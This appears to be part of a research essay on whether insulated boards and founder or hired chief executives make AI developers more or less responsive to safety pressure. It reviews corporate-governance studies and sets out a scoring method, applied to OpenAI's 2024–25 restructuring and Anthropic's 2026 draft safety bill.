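Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI will soon have another crisis like the one in 2023, because it has new directors, its rivals are strong and its engineers could leave. The Foundation's directors also have more money to distribute when the company profits. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over the decades as unknown successors replace the current directors. At Ben & Jerry's, the original directors had served quietly on the old public board, and the conflict came under later directors whom nobody had in mind in 2000. A board that chooses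 its own members can change its character while its charter stays the same, so its structure alone is a poor guide to what it will do.

### Evidence from takeover protection

Studies of ordinary companies offer much larger samples. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its directors' wishes and usually replaces its managers. Laws and court rulings that obstruct such bids insulate managers from one of the strongest threats investors can make. They also affect companies that did not ask for them, which helps researchers separate cause from effect. A founder who keeps control through supervoting shares may also care about the local community, so simply comparing companies with and without such shares can mislead.

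*With Greater Power Comes Greater Responsibility?* (Kacperczyk, 2009) uses three Delaware court cases from 1994 to 1996 that strengthened the "poison pill", a defence that dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by letting shareholders buy new stock at a discount. The rulings mattered most at companies with staggered boards, where a buyer cannot quickly replace the directors and cancel the pill.

Kacperczyk studied 878 US companies between 1991 and 2002, comparing 221 Delaware companies that had staggered boards with the other 657, before and after 1996. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes any extra change in the protected group to protection, assuming the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Kacperczyk also checked 1993 and 1994 and found no sign that the protected companies had already begun to diverge.

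The outcome measure came from KLD, an investment adviser that rated how companies treated various stakeholders. A company counted as attentive to a group if it had at least one "strength" in that category.

| Group | Estimated effect (standard error) | Odds of a strength multiplied by | Statistical support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community | 1.40 (0.26) | 4.1 | Strong |
| Environment | 1.21 (0.26) | 3.3 | Strong |
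| Minorities | 0.42 (0.26) | 1.5 | None |
| Customers | 0.34 (0.30) | 1.4 | None |
| Employees | 0.10 (0.23) | 1.1 | None |
| Any of the five | 0.51 (0.26) | 1.7 | Weak |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On average, 26% of the ratings showed a community strength. At face value, a company with a 26% chance of a strength before the rulings would have had a chance of about 59% afterwards. This is a very large effect for a change in takeover law, and the measure is generous because a company could earn a strength for its donations while it polluted a river. However, Kacperczyk got similar results after subtracting the "concerns" that KLD also recorded.

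These results support the shelter argument, but managers might have been spending shareholders' money to make themselves popular. Kacperczyk tested this using the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, which averaged 1.68. Among companies with no strengths, protection was associated with a fall of 0.29 in this ratio the following year. Attentive companies did better by 0.26, which offset nearly all of that fall. Kacperczyk concluded that protection had freed managers to make investments that pay off slowly. The evidence that attention to stakeholders did little financial harm is stronger than the evidence that it brought a financial gain, because the 0.26 is only weakly significant and the advantage had faded by the third year.

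A side result of the study counts against the shelter argument. Companies in which a pension fund held a larger stake were more likely to have a strength. This is only an association, but it suggests that some investors favour social spending and that shutting out all investors has a drawback.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used data on individual plants to study state laws against takeovers. A company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where its plants are, so they could compare plants in the same place whose owners were under different laws. They found that wages rose after managers gained protection from takeovers, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. They suggested that insulated managers may care more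 about a quiet life than about expanding their companies.

Employees gained in one study but not in the other. The financial results also conflict, since the plants became less profitable while Kacperczyk's attentive companies roughly held their value. Different measures may explain part of this. A pay rise need not produce a KLD strength, and protected companies with no strengths did lose value in Kacperczyk's sample, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan would expect. In both studies, some group other than shareholders gained when managers became more secure in their jobs. But the managers chose which group, and they may have chosen whichever was easiest to please.

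Supervoting shares insulate a board more than takeover protection does, because investors cannot vote the directors out even over several years. Google's founders defended keeping a majority of the votes partly as protection against hostile takeovers, so Kacperczyk's results have some bearing on Alphabet and Meta, but they do not show what happens when nobody can remove the person in charge.

### From pollution to AI safety

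Neighbours notice a polluted river, and a rating firm can score a company's pollution and community relations every year. But a disaster caused by AI may be rare, very large and hard to trace to one decision. Suppose thorough testing cuts Brackwater's yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and its five-year chance from about 9.6% to 4.9%. Even without testing, the company would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster over those five years, so its directors might conclude that testing is unnecessary.

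By Kacperczyk's reasoning, insulating a board from investors helps most when the stock market is slow to value an investment, so it should help AI safety a great deal, because investors may never reward a company for preventing a disaster. But an insulated board gets no reward for prevention either, so its directors would have to keep funding safety year after year out of conviction, which neither study measured.

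AI safety also resembles product quality, since much of it concerns what a model does for the people who use it. Kacperczyk used KLD's product quality ratings to measure attention to customers and found that takeover protection had no clear effect on those ratings.

A large company can fund a community programme with a tiny part of its revenue, but an AI developer may lose its lead if it delays by a few months. Takeover protection does not shield a board from competitors or from the risk of losing staff to them.

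The studies therefore suggest that a developer whose board is protected from investors will refuse investors' demands more often and do more of the safety work that is visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing research and making grants. They give little reason to expect it to delay a profitable model for longer than a rival whose board is exposed to investor pressure.

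## What professional managers should be expected to do

In Kacperczyk's study and in Bertrand and Mullainathan's, managers followed their own preferences more freely once investors could no longer threaten them. A chief executive who founded the company may have different preferences from one the board hired, and has different things to lose.

### Founder, controlling owner or professional manager

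A chief executive who can elect most of the directors with his or her own votes is a controlling owner, even if he or she also founded the company. Among the rest, those who helped to start the company are founders, and the others are professional managers.

| Company | Chief executive | Type | Who can dismiss him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Controlling owner, also a founder | Nobody, without his consent |
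| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Controlling owner, also a founder | Nobody, without his consent |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Founder | A board that the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Founder | A board whose majority the Trust elects |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Professional manager | A board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace together |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Professional manager | A board that ordinary shareholders elect |

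Altman belongs with the founders rather than the hired managers, although he has little financial stake in OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he holds no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. His salary is about $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, while his co-founder Greg Brockman had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman, but when an earlier board did, about 700 people threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Few hired managers could expect that support.

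Amodei is a founder, but a board chosen by the Trust could dismiss him. After the listing he held 3.2% of Anthropic's Class A shares, Financial Express reports, and he needs the support of three of the other six co-founders to direct the founders' joint majority of the general vote. He therefore looks much more exposed to dismissal than Zuckerberg. But the trustees must consult the chief executive on appointments, according to Whitehead, and thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees back them. Trustees who tried to remove Amodei might therefore fail.

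Pichai joined Google as an employee in 2004 and has run it since 2015, and his board answers to Google's two founders. Nadella, who has run Microsoft since 2014, also rose through the ranks, but his board answers to ordinary investors. Pichai has the same kind of job as Nadella, but founders control the votes at his company, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. The table therefore records the type of manager and the power to dismiss him separately.

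The chief executives also differ in how much safety spending costs them personally. The $100 million safety programme would cost Zuckerberg $13 million at Meta, but Amodei, who owns just under 2% of Anthropic, would lose about $1.8 million. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would cut Amodei's cost to about $350,000. Altman would lose almost nothing because he has no equity. He has called this "trust-destroying", because most people do not think that way about money. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". Someone with that motive might accept a costly delay but still refuse an outside veto.

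### Reasons to respond less, and more

Boards usually pay hired executives largely in shares, so a delay that lowers the share price also lowers their pay. Many serve only a few years, and the benefits of safety work may come after they leave. Nadella and Pichai, with more than ten years each, are exceptions. But executives can also lose their jobs after a disaster. Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg, a lifelong employee, nine months after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. The penalty was limited, since he still left with about $62 million.

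Suppose Brackwater hires a chief executive and gives her $60 million in shares, which she can sell in two years. Delaying a model would lower the share price by 5%, but it would also remove a 2% yearly risk of a disaster that would halve the price. Investors do not know about the risk, so the share price does not reflect it. The delay costs her $3 million. The chance of a disaster over two years is about 4%, so avoiding it saves her only $1.2 million on average, and she releases the model. If a disaster would also end a later career that she values at $50 million, the delay saves her another $2 million on average, and she slightly prefers to delay.

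A controlling owner with $100 billion in shares would lose $5 billion from the same delay. If he plans to hold them for ten years, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 18%, and avoiding it is worth about $9 billion to him, so he waits. But if he mistakenly believes the yearly risk is only 0.5%, he values avoiding a disaster at about $2.4 billion and releases the model. A hired manager can make the same mistake, but her directors can replace her.

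Founders may also care more about the company's reputation because it is partly their own, but for the same reason they may take criticism of its products personally. In 2021 Peloton, an exercise-equipment company led by its co-founder, John Foley, at first fought a US regulator's warning about its treadmills, then recalled them within weeks. A hired successor can cancel a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake of their own.

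Hired managers tend to rely more on formal procedure than founders do. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, a chapter on management practices, found that companies run by their founders scored lower on those practices, and suggests that formal processes can get in the way of a founder's pet projects. But a company can also use procedure to handle a complaint without acting on it. If 120 researchers ask Brackwater for more testing, the company might set up a review panel that reports a week after the release. A better procedure would require a named executive to answer the researchers in writing before the release. The chapter's scores don't show which kind of procedure a company has.

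On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A hired chief executive could not easily promise that, because business pressure often comes from the people who can dismiss hired managers. If Amodei kept the promise strictly, Anthropic would refuse a government that wanted more caution as well as an investor who wanted less.

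### Earnings pressure and injuries

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested how stock market pressure affects safety in ordinary workplaces, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). They matched injury records from the US workplace-safety regulator with company accounts, and picked out companies that had just met or barely beaten analysts' profit forecasts, because managers in that position have often strained to meet the forecast. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual sites, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

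Injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that had only just met their forecasts. OHS Insider puts the difference at roughly one worker injured in 24, compared with one in 27. Companies that missed their forecasts also had fewer injuries, so financial trouble alone does not explain the result. The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending and higher output per worker.

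The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where employers paid more compensation for injuries, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. In each case, somebody had made injuries expensive for the company soon after they happened. Few people can make skipping a test expensive for an AI developer in the same way, because the harm may come years later or not at all.

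Caskey and Ozel's result shows how a chief executive who depends on investors may come to neglect safety without deciding to, though they did not compare founders with hired managers. An unlisted company has no quarterly forecasts to meet. Altman gave safety as his reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Anthropic now faces those forecasts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Public investors cannot remove its founders, but a falling share price would still hurt staff who hold shares.

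### Who runs safer workplaces?

*Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2021) compared types of chief executive directly, using 31,924 yearly records from US sites between 2002 and 2011. Staff had more injuries where the chief executive had "ownership power", which Safety+Health's *‘Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces,’ researchers say* links to having founded the company. They had 1.75 fewer injuries per 100 full-time employees where the chief executive also chaired the board. Caskey and Ozel's rates for the same years are about four per 100, so the extra title probably can't explain a gap this large, and companies that combine the two jobs may be safer for other reasons. A hired manager can also have this kind of power, as Nadella does at Microsoft, where he holds both jobs.

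Another study of the same period classified more than 500 chief executives by the natural disasters that struck their home counties when they were between five and 15. Claims Journal (2026) reports that companies run by the most heavily exposed tenth had about 24% fewer injuries. Because executives don't choose which disasters they grow up with, this is better evidence that a manager's own values matter than a comparison of job titles. The effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. In Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?*, Michel Magnan, one of the researchers, says that less powerful chief executives back down when their boards argue that safety costs too much.

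Public opinion also has less influence on powerful chief executives. *Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?* (2024) argues that workplaces are safer under chief executives who look greedy, presumably because these executives expect harsher blame for an accident. The relationship was weaker where the chief executive was insulated from observers' reactions. This is some of the most direct evidence that insulation makes leaders less responsive, although it concerns chief executives, not boards.

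### Families, founders and pollution

*Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 US companies that had to report toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. It counted 101 as family firms because family members owned or controlled at least 5% of the voting stock, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unsoiled Reputations*. The family firms had better environmental records, particularly close to home, whether or not the chief executive belonged to the family. Hired managers at family firms therefore seem to behave much as the family wants, which suggests that Pichai's conduct will reflect the wishes of Page and Brin.

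Among the non-family companies, those whose chief executives held more stock polluted more, which supports the worry about paying managers in shares. However, a research brief from the Smith School of Business reports that companies with high managerial ownership had fewer crises over harmful products. Both findings can be true, because customers stop buying a dangerous product, while most victims of pollution were never customers. By this reasoning, owning shares gives an AI executive a good reason to protect paying users but a weaker one to protect everyone else.

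The family advantage mostly disappears in newer and larger data on carbon emissions. In the working paper *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (2024, revised 2026), Dyck, Lins and colleagues studied 3,769 companies outside the United States. They used AI models to rate each controlling family's environmental commitment from its public record, including donations and advocacy. Compared with widely held companies, those controlled by families with little commitment emitted about 25% more, and those controlled by committed families emitted about the same.

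Committed families' companies emitted 10–24% less than widely held ones where cutting emissions was relatively cheap. But family companies emitted about 20–50% more where it was expensive, whatever the family believed. An earlier study by Borsuk and others found lower emissions at family firms, but Dyck and colleagues note that about two-thirds of its figures were estimates rather than companies' own reports.

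Carbon emissions are probably a better guide to AI risk than toxic waste. They do no special harm to the neighbours whose good opinion a controlling family wants, and a serious AI accident might not either. Postponing a leading model is also expensive, so a founder's convictions should affect research grants more than release dates. The comparison is loose, though, because many controlling families inherited old businesses rather than founding young ones.

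Evidence on founders is mixed. Block and Wagner (2010), in *Corporate Social Responsibility in Large Family and Founder Firms*, found fewer social-responsibility problems where families or founders held more of the shares, and more problems where institutional investors did. Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023), in *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, found that the SEC was 18% more likely to investigate companies run by their founders, although shareholders sued these companies less often. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, but the higher rate fits the idea that hired managers have stronger habits of compliance. It also suggests that a low number of shareholder lawsuits is weak evidence of good conduct at a founder-run company.

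Founders may also respond differently to different kinds of demand. A survey of 205 Polish companies, summarised by FFI, an institute for family businesses, found that founder-controlled firms did less for stakeholders only when the activity threatened the founders' control. According to FFI Practitioner, founders were present in 191 of the companies, which leaves only 14 for comparison. If the finding holds for AI developers, founders will agree to extra safety research more readily than to an outside auditor who can stop a release.

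### Separating the manager from the board

Professional managers and insulated boards do not always come together.

| | Board insulated from ordinary investors | Board exposed to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional manager | Alphabet | Microsoft |
| Founder | OpenAI, Anthropic | None of the six |
| Controlling owner | Meta, SpaceX | Impossible by definition |

Only Alphabet has both a hired manager and an insulated board. The unusual boards at OpenAI and Anthropic oversee founders, so a complaint about unaccountable hired managers does not apply to either company. An observer can compare Alphabet with Microsoft to see the effect of insulation under a hired manager, and with the other four to see the effect of having a hired manager under an insulated board.

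Suppose companies' average response scores run from 0 to 1, and the four founder-run developers average 0.4, Alphabet 0.5 and Microsoft 0.6. Insulation then appears to lower the score by 0.1, and a hired manager appears to raise it by 0.1. If an unrelated lawsuit had made Alphabet more defensive and lowered its score to 0.3, insulation would appear to lower the score by 0.3, and a hired manager would appear to lower it by 0.1 instead of raising it.

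A change of chief executive under the same voting structure would be better evidence. Alphabet had one in 2019, when Pichai replaced Page and the founders kept their votes, but Pichai had already been running Google for four years. Anthropic may provide another after its founders' special share lapses, because a hired chief executive could then run the company while the Trust still elects a majority of the board.

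## How to record pressure and score a company's response

An average response score is only as reliable as the list of episodes it is based on. Someone who builds the list from memory will recall the famous concessions and scandals and miss the rest. The observer has to decide what counts as pressure before searching, then record every case that qualifies, however the company responded.

### What goes on the list

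A demand belongs on the list if it has a date, a group that made it, a particular decision the group wanted changed, and a source that other people can check. "Test the next model for six more weeks" is specific enough, while "take safety more seriously" is too vague. A change that nobody has objected to stays off the list, even if it looks important. For example, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, according to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. That edit would belong on the list only if a group asked OpenAI to undo it.

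One campaign often contains several requests. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, studied more than 600 actions over environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003, by groups that have no direct business with the company, such as campaigners. They argued that a group's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company. The same group can be strong on one request and weak on another, so each row of the list should hold one group, one request and one company. If the group repeats the request a year later, the observer adds the new date to the existing row.

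The observer measures response time from the first dated demand after the decision became public. Measuring from the loudest demand makes companies seem faster than they were, because that demand often comes just before they concede. The observer also records a direction for each row (more caution, less caution or unclear) and averages the "more caution" and "less caution" rows separately.

The search for cases of pressure should not depend on how the company responded. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, searched news reports for the names of 300 large US companies together with the word "boycott". They found 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2009, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. A list drawn from campaigners' own accounts of their victories would have included those 47 cases and few of the other 163, making companies appear to concede far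 more often than they did. For AI developers, the equivalent is to search shareholder proposals, court filings, open letters and letters to attorneys general over a fixed period, because these documents exist whether or not the company gave way.

Even a complete list of episodes is not a random sample, because campaigners choose their targets. For this reason, Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, studied the choice of target alongside the company's response. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that campaigners most often target the companies that have been most receptive in the past and those that have been most resistant. A long list of episodes is therefore not a sign of misconduct, and a developer with only two or three may just have attracted little attention from campaigners.

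### How strong was the pressure?

The observer should rate the strength of each demand before looking at the company's response. Press coverage tends to grow once a company gives in, so an observer who rates the demand afterwards will count that extra coverage as a cause of the concession.

| Measure | Weak (1) | Moderate (2) | Strong (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories, as a share of the group that could withhold something | Under 5% | 5–30% | Over 30% |
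| Votes, leaving out a controlling founder's | Under 20% | 20–50% | Over 50% |
| National news outlets covering the demand in its first two weeks | 1–4 | 5–19 | 20 or more |
| Money at risk, as a share of yearly revenue | Under 1% | 1–10% | Over 10% |

These cut-off points are arbitrary, and others would work as well if the observer sets them in advance and uses them for every company. A measure that does not apply scores 0.

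The overall strength is the highest of the four ratings, because one strong threat can be enough. The states that sued Meta over child safety had no votes or petition, but the penalties they were preparing to seek rate 3. At the hypothetical Brackwater, 120 researchers wanted more testing. They were 30% of its research staff, which rates 2.

Comparing responses only among episodes of equal strength is cruder but safer than dividing the response by the strength to get a single figure for responsiveness. Division treats a strength of 2 as exactly twice a strength of 1, and nothing in the table supports that.

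### Boards and majority votes

The most careful earlier measure covers shareholder proposals that won a majority of the votes cast despite the board's opposition. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders*, collected 620 of these from large US companies between 1997 and 2004. All were non-binding and concerned corporate governance, such as removing takeover defences. They counted a proposal as implemented if the board took a significant step towards carrying it out, in part or in full, within a year of the vote.

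By that rule boards implemented 193 proposals, or 31.1%. But many proposals came back year after year, including one that Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, ignored even though it won a majority six years in a row. When Ertimur and colleagues treated each proposal's whole history at a company as one case, boards had eventually implemented 50.3%. The rate rose by more than half only because the counting changed. A list of pressure episodes that gives a repeated demand a new row each year will make companies look more stubborn than one that keeps it in a single row.

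Pressure predicted how boards responded to proposals. Other things equal, a proposal with 70% of the vote was about 10% more likely to succeed than one with 55%, and proposals from unions and institutions did better than those from individuals. Boards were also more likely to act if another company in their industry had recently accepted a similar proposal. The usual indicators of good governance, including board independence and the strength of shareholders' rights, did not predict the response after controlling for pressure.

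That last finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that insulated boards respond less, since weak shareholder rights are a form of insulation. But the study's sample limits how far it applies to AI developers. A founder who casts most of the votes can keep any proposal below a majority, so the boards most insulated from investors could not enter the sample. The researchers also left out social and environmental proposals, which are closer to safety, though none of those won a majority between 2002 and 2004.

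Boards seem much less likely to implement a proposal that fails to win a majority. Ertimur and colleagues found that boards had implemented four of 126 proposals that won between 30% and 50% of the vote.

The study also found that outside directors who implemented a majority proposal were about one-fifth less likely to leave that board within the following year, and about one-fifth less likely to lose seats on other boards. The second result suggests that a director who sits on other boards may have a reason to listen to investors even if they cannot remove him or her from this one.

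### Companies and campaigners

McDonnell and colleagues used shareholder proposals on social issues to distinguish companies that fight their critics from companies that merely ignore them. Boycotts were less useful for this because news reports usually show only whether the target gave in. A company could respond to a proposal by agreeing to it, in which case the sponsor withdrew it, by letting it go to a vote, or by asking the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave it off the ballot. The researchers coded the last response as hostile.

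They combined a year's responses into a score from −1 to 1. If a company received *V* proposals, agreed to *P* and challenged *N*, and agreed to more than it challenged, its score was

*P*(*P* − *N*) / *V*².

If a company challenged more proposals than it agreed to, *N* replaced the first *P*, making the score negative. A company that received ten proposals, agreed to four, challenged one and let five go to a vote would score 4 × 3 / 100, or 0.12. A company that received one proposal and agreed to it would score 1, more than eight times as high, with a quarter as many concessions. The formula is a poor choice for AI developers because most of them have few episodes in any year. Its three categories are still useful, though the method has become harder to copy exactly since the Commission's staff stopped reviewing exclusions.

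The researchers then looked at companies that had set up a board committee on social responsibility or begun to publish a report on it. They paired 121 of these cases with similar companies that had done neither. The first group became more receptive than the second, and the difference lasted for up to four years. Part of the difference arose because the comparison companies grew less receptive over the same period.

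Companies with a new committee or report were more responsive to campaigners, but an outside rating of their social responsibility did not show a matching rise, so responsiveness and safety need separate measures. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, which might raise their response scores however insulated their boards are. An observer should record the date when a developer creates such a committee.

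Companies have been more responsive to groups with more money and to requests on issues the public seems to regard as legitimate, according to the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014). They also respond better when a group has approached several companies at once. A demand made of every leading AI developer may therefore get a better answer than the same demand made of only one, regardless of board structure.

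### The response score

The scale below has five levels.

| Level | Score | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | The company stays silent, refuses, or defends its decision |
| Statement | 0.25 | It concedes a point or promises a change, but acts as before |
| Partial change | 0.5 | It changes its conduct by less than the group asked |
| Full change | 1 | It does what the group asked |
| Reversed later | 0.25 | It made a change and then undid most of it |

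A company that makes a change and later undoes it gets the same score as one that promised a change and never delivered. The observer still labels the two cases differently and records the original level beside the "reversed later" label. "Reversed" means that the company undid its concession. A company that drops its own plan because of criticism has made a full change, and the level becomes "reversed later" only if the company revives the plan.

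With each score, the observer records the number of days from the demand to the response and whether outsiders can verify the change without taking the company's word for it. A published contract passes that test, but an announcement about internal testing usually does not. A year after the change, the observer checks whether it has lasted. For a score of 0, the observer should also note whether the company ignored the group or fought it, a distinction McDonnell and colleagues make.

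The observer scores each row 90 days after the first demand and again after a year. Ertimur and colleagues chose a year partly because a later change is less likely to be a response to the vote. The 90-day score is included because AI developers release models much faster than companies rewrite their bylaws, and a promise of more testing does little good if it comes after the release.

The score depends on what the company did, whatever reason it gave. An earlier study counted only changes that a company publicly linked to the proposal. Ertimur and colleagues rejected that rule because a company may hide the link to avoid encouraging other groups, or claim one to flatter shareholders. Their own rule counts some changes that the proposal did not cause, so each row of the record needs a list of other likely causes to be weighed later.

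The numbers attached to the levels are arbitrary too. Suppose one developer answers four demands with four statements and averages 0.25. Another ignores three demands, makes one partial change and averages 0.125. If statements scored 0, the first would average 0 and the second would rank higher. The observer should publish the levels along with the averages and recalculate with statements at 0. If two companies swap places, their original order depended on the credit given for statements.

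### Two scorers

Two people, preferably one who admires the company and one who distrusts it, should independently score every row from the same documents. The percentage of rows they agree on is a misleading measure of how well the rules work, because if most rows are refusals, two people who wrote "none" in nearly every row without reading anything would agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance. If *p* is the share of rows on which the scorers agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by luck given how often each uses each level, then

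*κ* = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

For example, two scorers might rate the same 20 episodes. The first scores 10 as none, five as statements, three as partial changes and two as full changes. The second's counts are eight, six, four and two. They agree on 15 of the 20, so *p* is 0.75. They would agree on 0.315 of the episodes by chance, which is (10 × 8 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 400. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is respectable, but the scorers still disagree on a quarter of the episodes. They should publish both sets of scores and explain the disagreements, since averaging the scores would hide the cases where the rules are unclear.

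Kappa is not very informative with fewer than about two dozen rows, so with only a few episodes it is more useful to look at exactly where the scorers disagree.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would hold shares in the business but no longer control it. On 5 May 2025 the company withdrew that part of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the change to what it had heard from civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

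This may not count as a safety episode, because nobody was asking for a test or a delay. It still belongs on the list because control of the company determines who can stop a release, but a scorer should mark it as indirect.

Investors had been pressing in the other direction. The Conversation reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits. The list therefore needs at least three rows.

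| Who asked | For what | Direction | Response | Score after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civic leaders and the attorneys general | Keep the nonprofit in control | More oversight | Withdrew the plan in May 2025 | 1, or 0.5 |
| A coalition of California nonprofits | Transfer all assets to an independent nonprofit | More oversight | Kept the assets, and gave the Foundation 26% of the shares | 0, or 0.5 |
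| Investors in the 2024 round | Shares with uncapped profits | Less oversight | New structure in October 2025 | 1 |

Most people would score the top row as a full change. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and still did so in late 2026, which outsiders can verify from the published agreement with California. A scorer who preferred 0.5 could reasonably cite the overlap between the two boards. A worse reason is The Conversation's claim that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping about a quarter of the stock. The Foundation controls the board through its Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake.

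The coalition's row is harder to score. The coalition wanted all the assets in independent hands. The Foundation received a 26% stake, which a generous scorer might call a partial change, but the Foundation was already part of OpenAI. For comparison, when Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation.

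The investors seem to have got most of what they wanted. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the October agreement. OpenAI found a structure that gave the investors their uncapped shares and left the nonprofit in control, so demands that looked incompatible in December 2024 were only partly incompatible. Scoring the rows separately records this, whereas a single row labelled "restructuring" would have forced the scorer to decide which side had won.

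The date of the check affects the score more than any of these judgments. OpenAI withdrew the plan 129 days after announcing it, so the top row scores 0 at the 90-day check and 1 at one year. The start date matters too. The campaign Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the attorneys general in late April 2025. Treating that letter as the first demand would suggest that OpenAI gave way in about two weeks, although the argument had been going on for months.

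The largest disagreement is about how strong the pressure was. It rates 3 because the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the conversion, and because $6.6 billion from investors depended on the conversion, far more than 10% of OpenAI's yearly revenue at the time. A scorer who sees only the open letters would rate the pressure as weak to moderate, which would make OpenAI look very responsive. Fried and Reiter also attribute OpenAI's difficulty in curbing its guardians in 2025 to its origins as a nonprofit that the two states regulate. OpenAI's concessions to officials with that much legal power are weak evidence of how it treats people without it.

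### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft of a federal AI safety law. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. Wiblin adds that the order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Developers could pay the evaluators who examined them, and the bill would override some state laws.

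Safety advocates objected at once. Nathan Calvin wrote that he was "viscerally angry" at parts of the bill and thought it would protect the public less than existing law does (quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and its access rules for auditors an improvement, but he also found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

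Unlike the other critics, David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, said the draft's lower threshold for regulating a system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). His objection gets its own row, marked as a demand for less regulation.

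Anthropic's first reaction scores 0. A spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)). Two days after the leak, on Sunday 18 October, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, published a longer reply, which thezvi goes through point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds, and that proposals on evaluators would follow. He mostly defended the draft's position on how much the government must prove before a court blocks a model.

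These statements score 0.25. Scorers might disagree about the burden of proof, where a strict reader would record no statement. The Russian report says Anthropic would clarify this point, but Cimino promised only further dialogue. Scorers should use the company's original text where it exists, because a summary can make a polite phrase read like a commitment.

Wiblin thought the promised rewrite was too narrow because it did not clearly let states halt the training or release of a model. He also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but had attributed the problem to communication.

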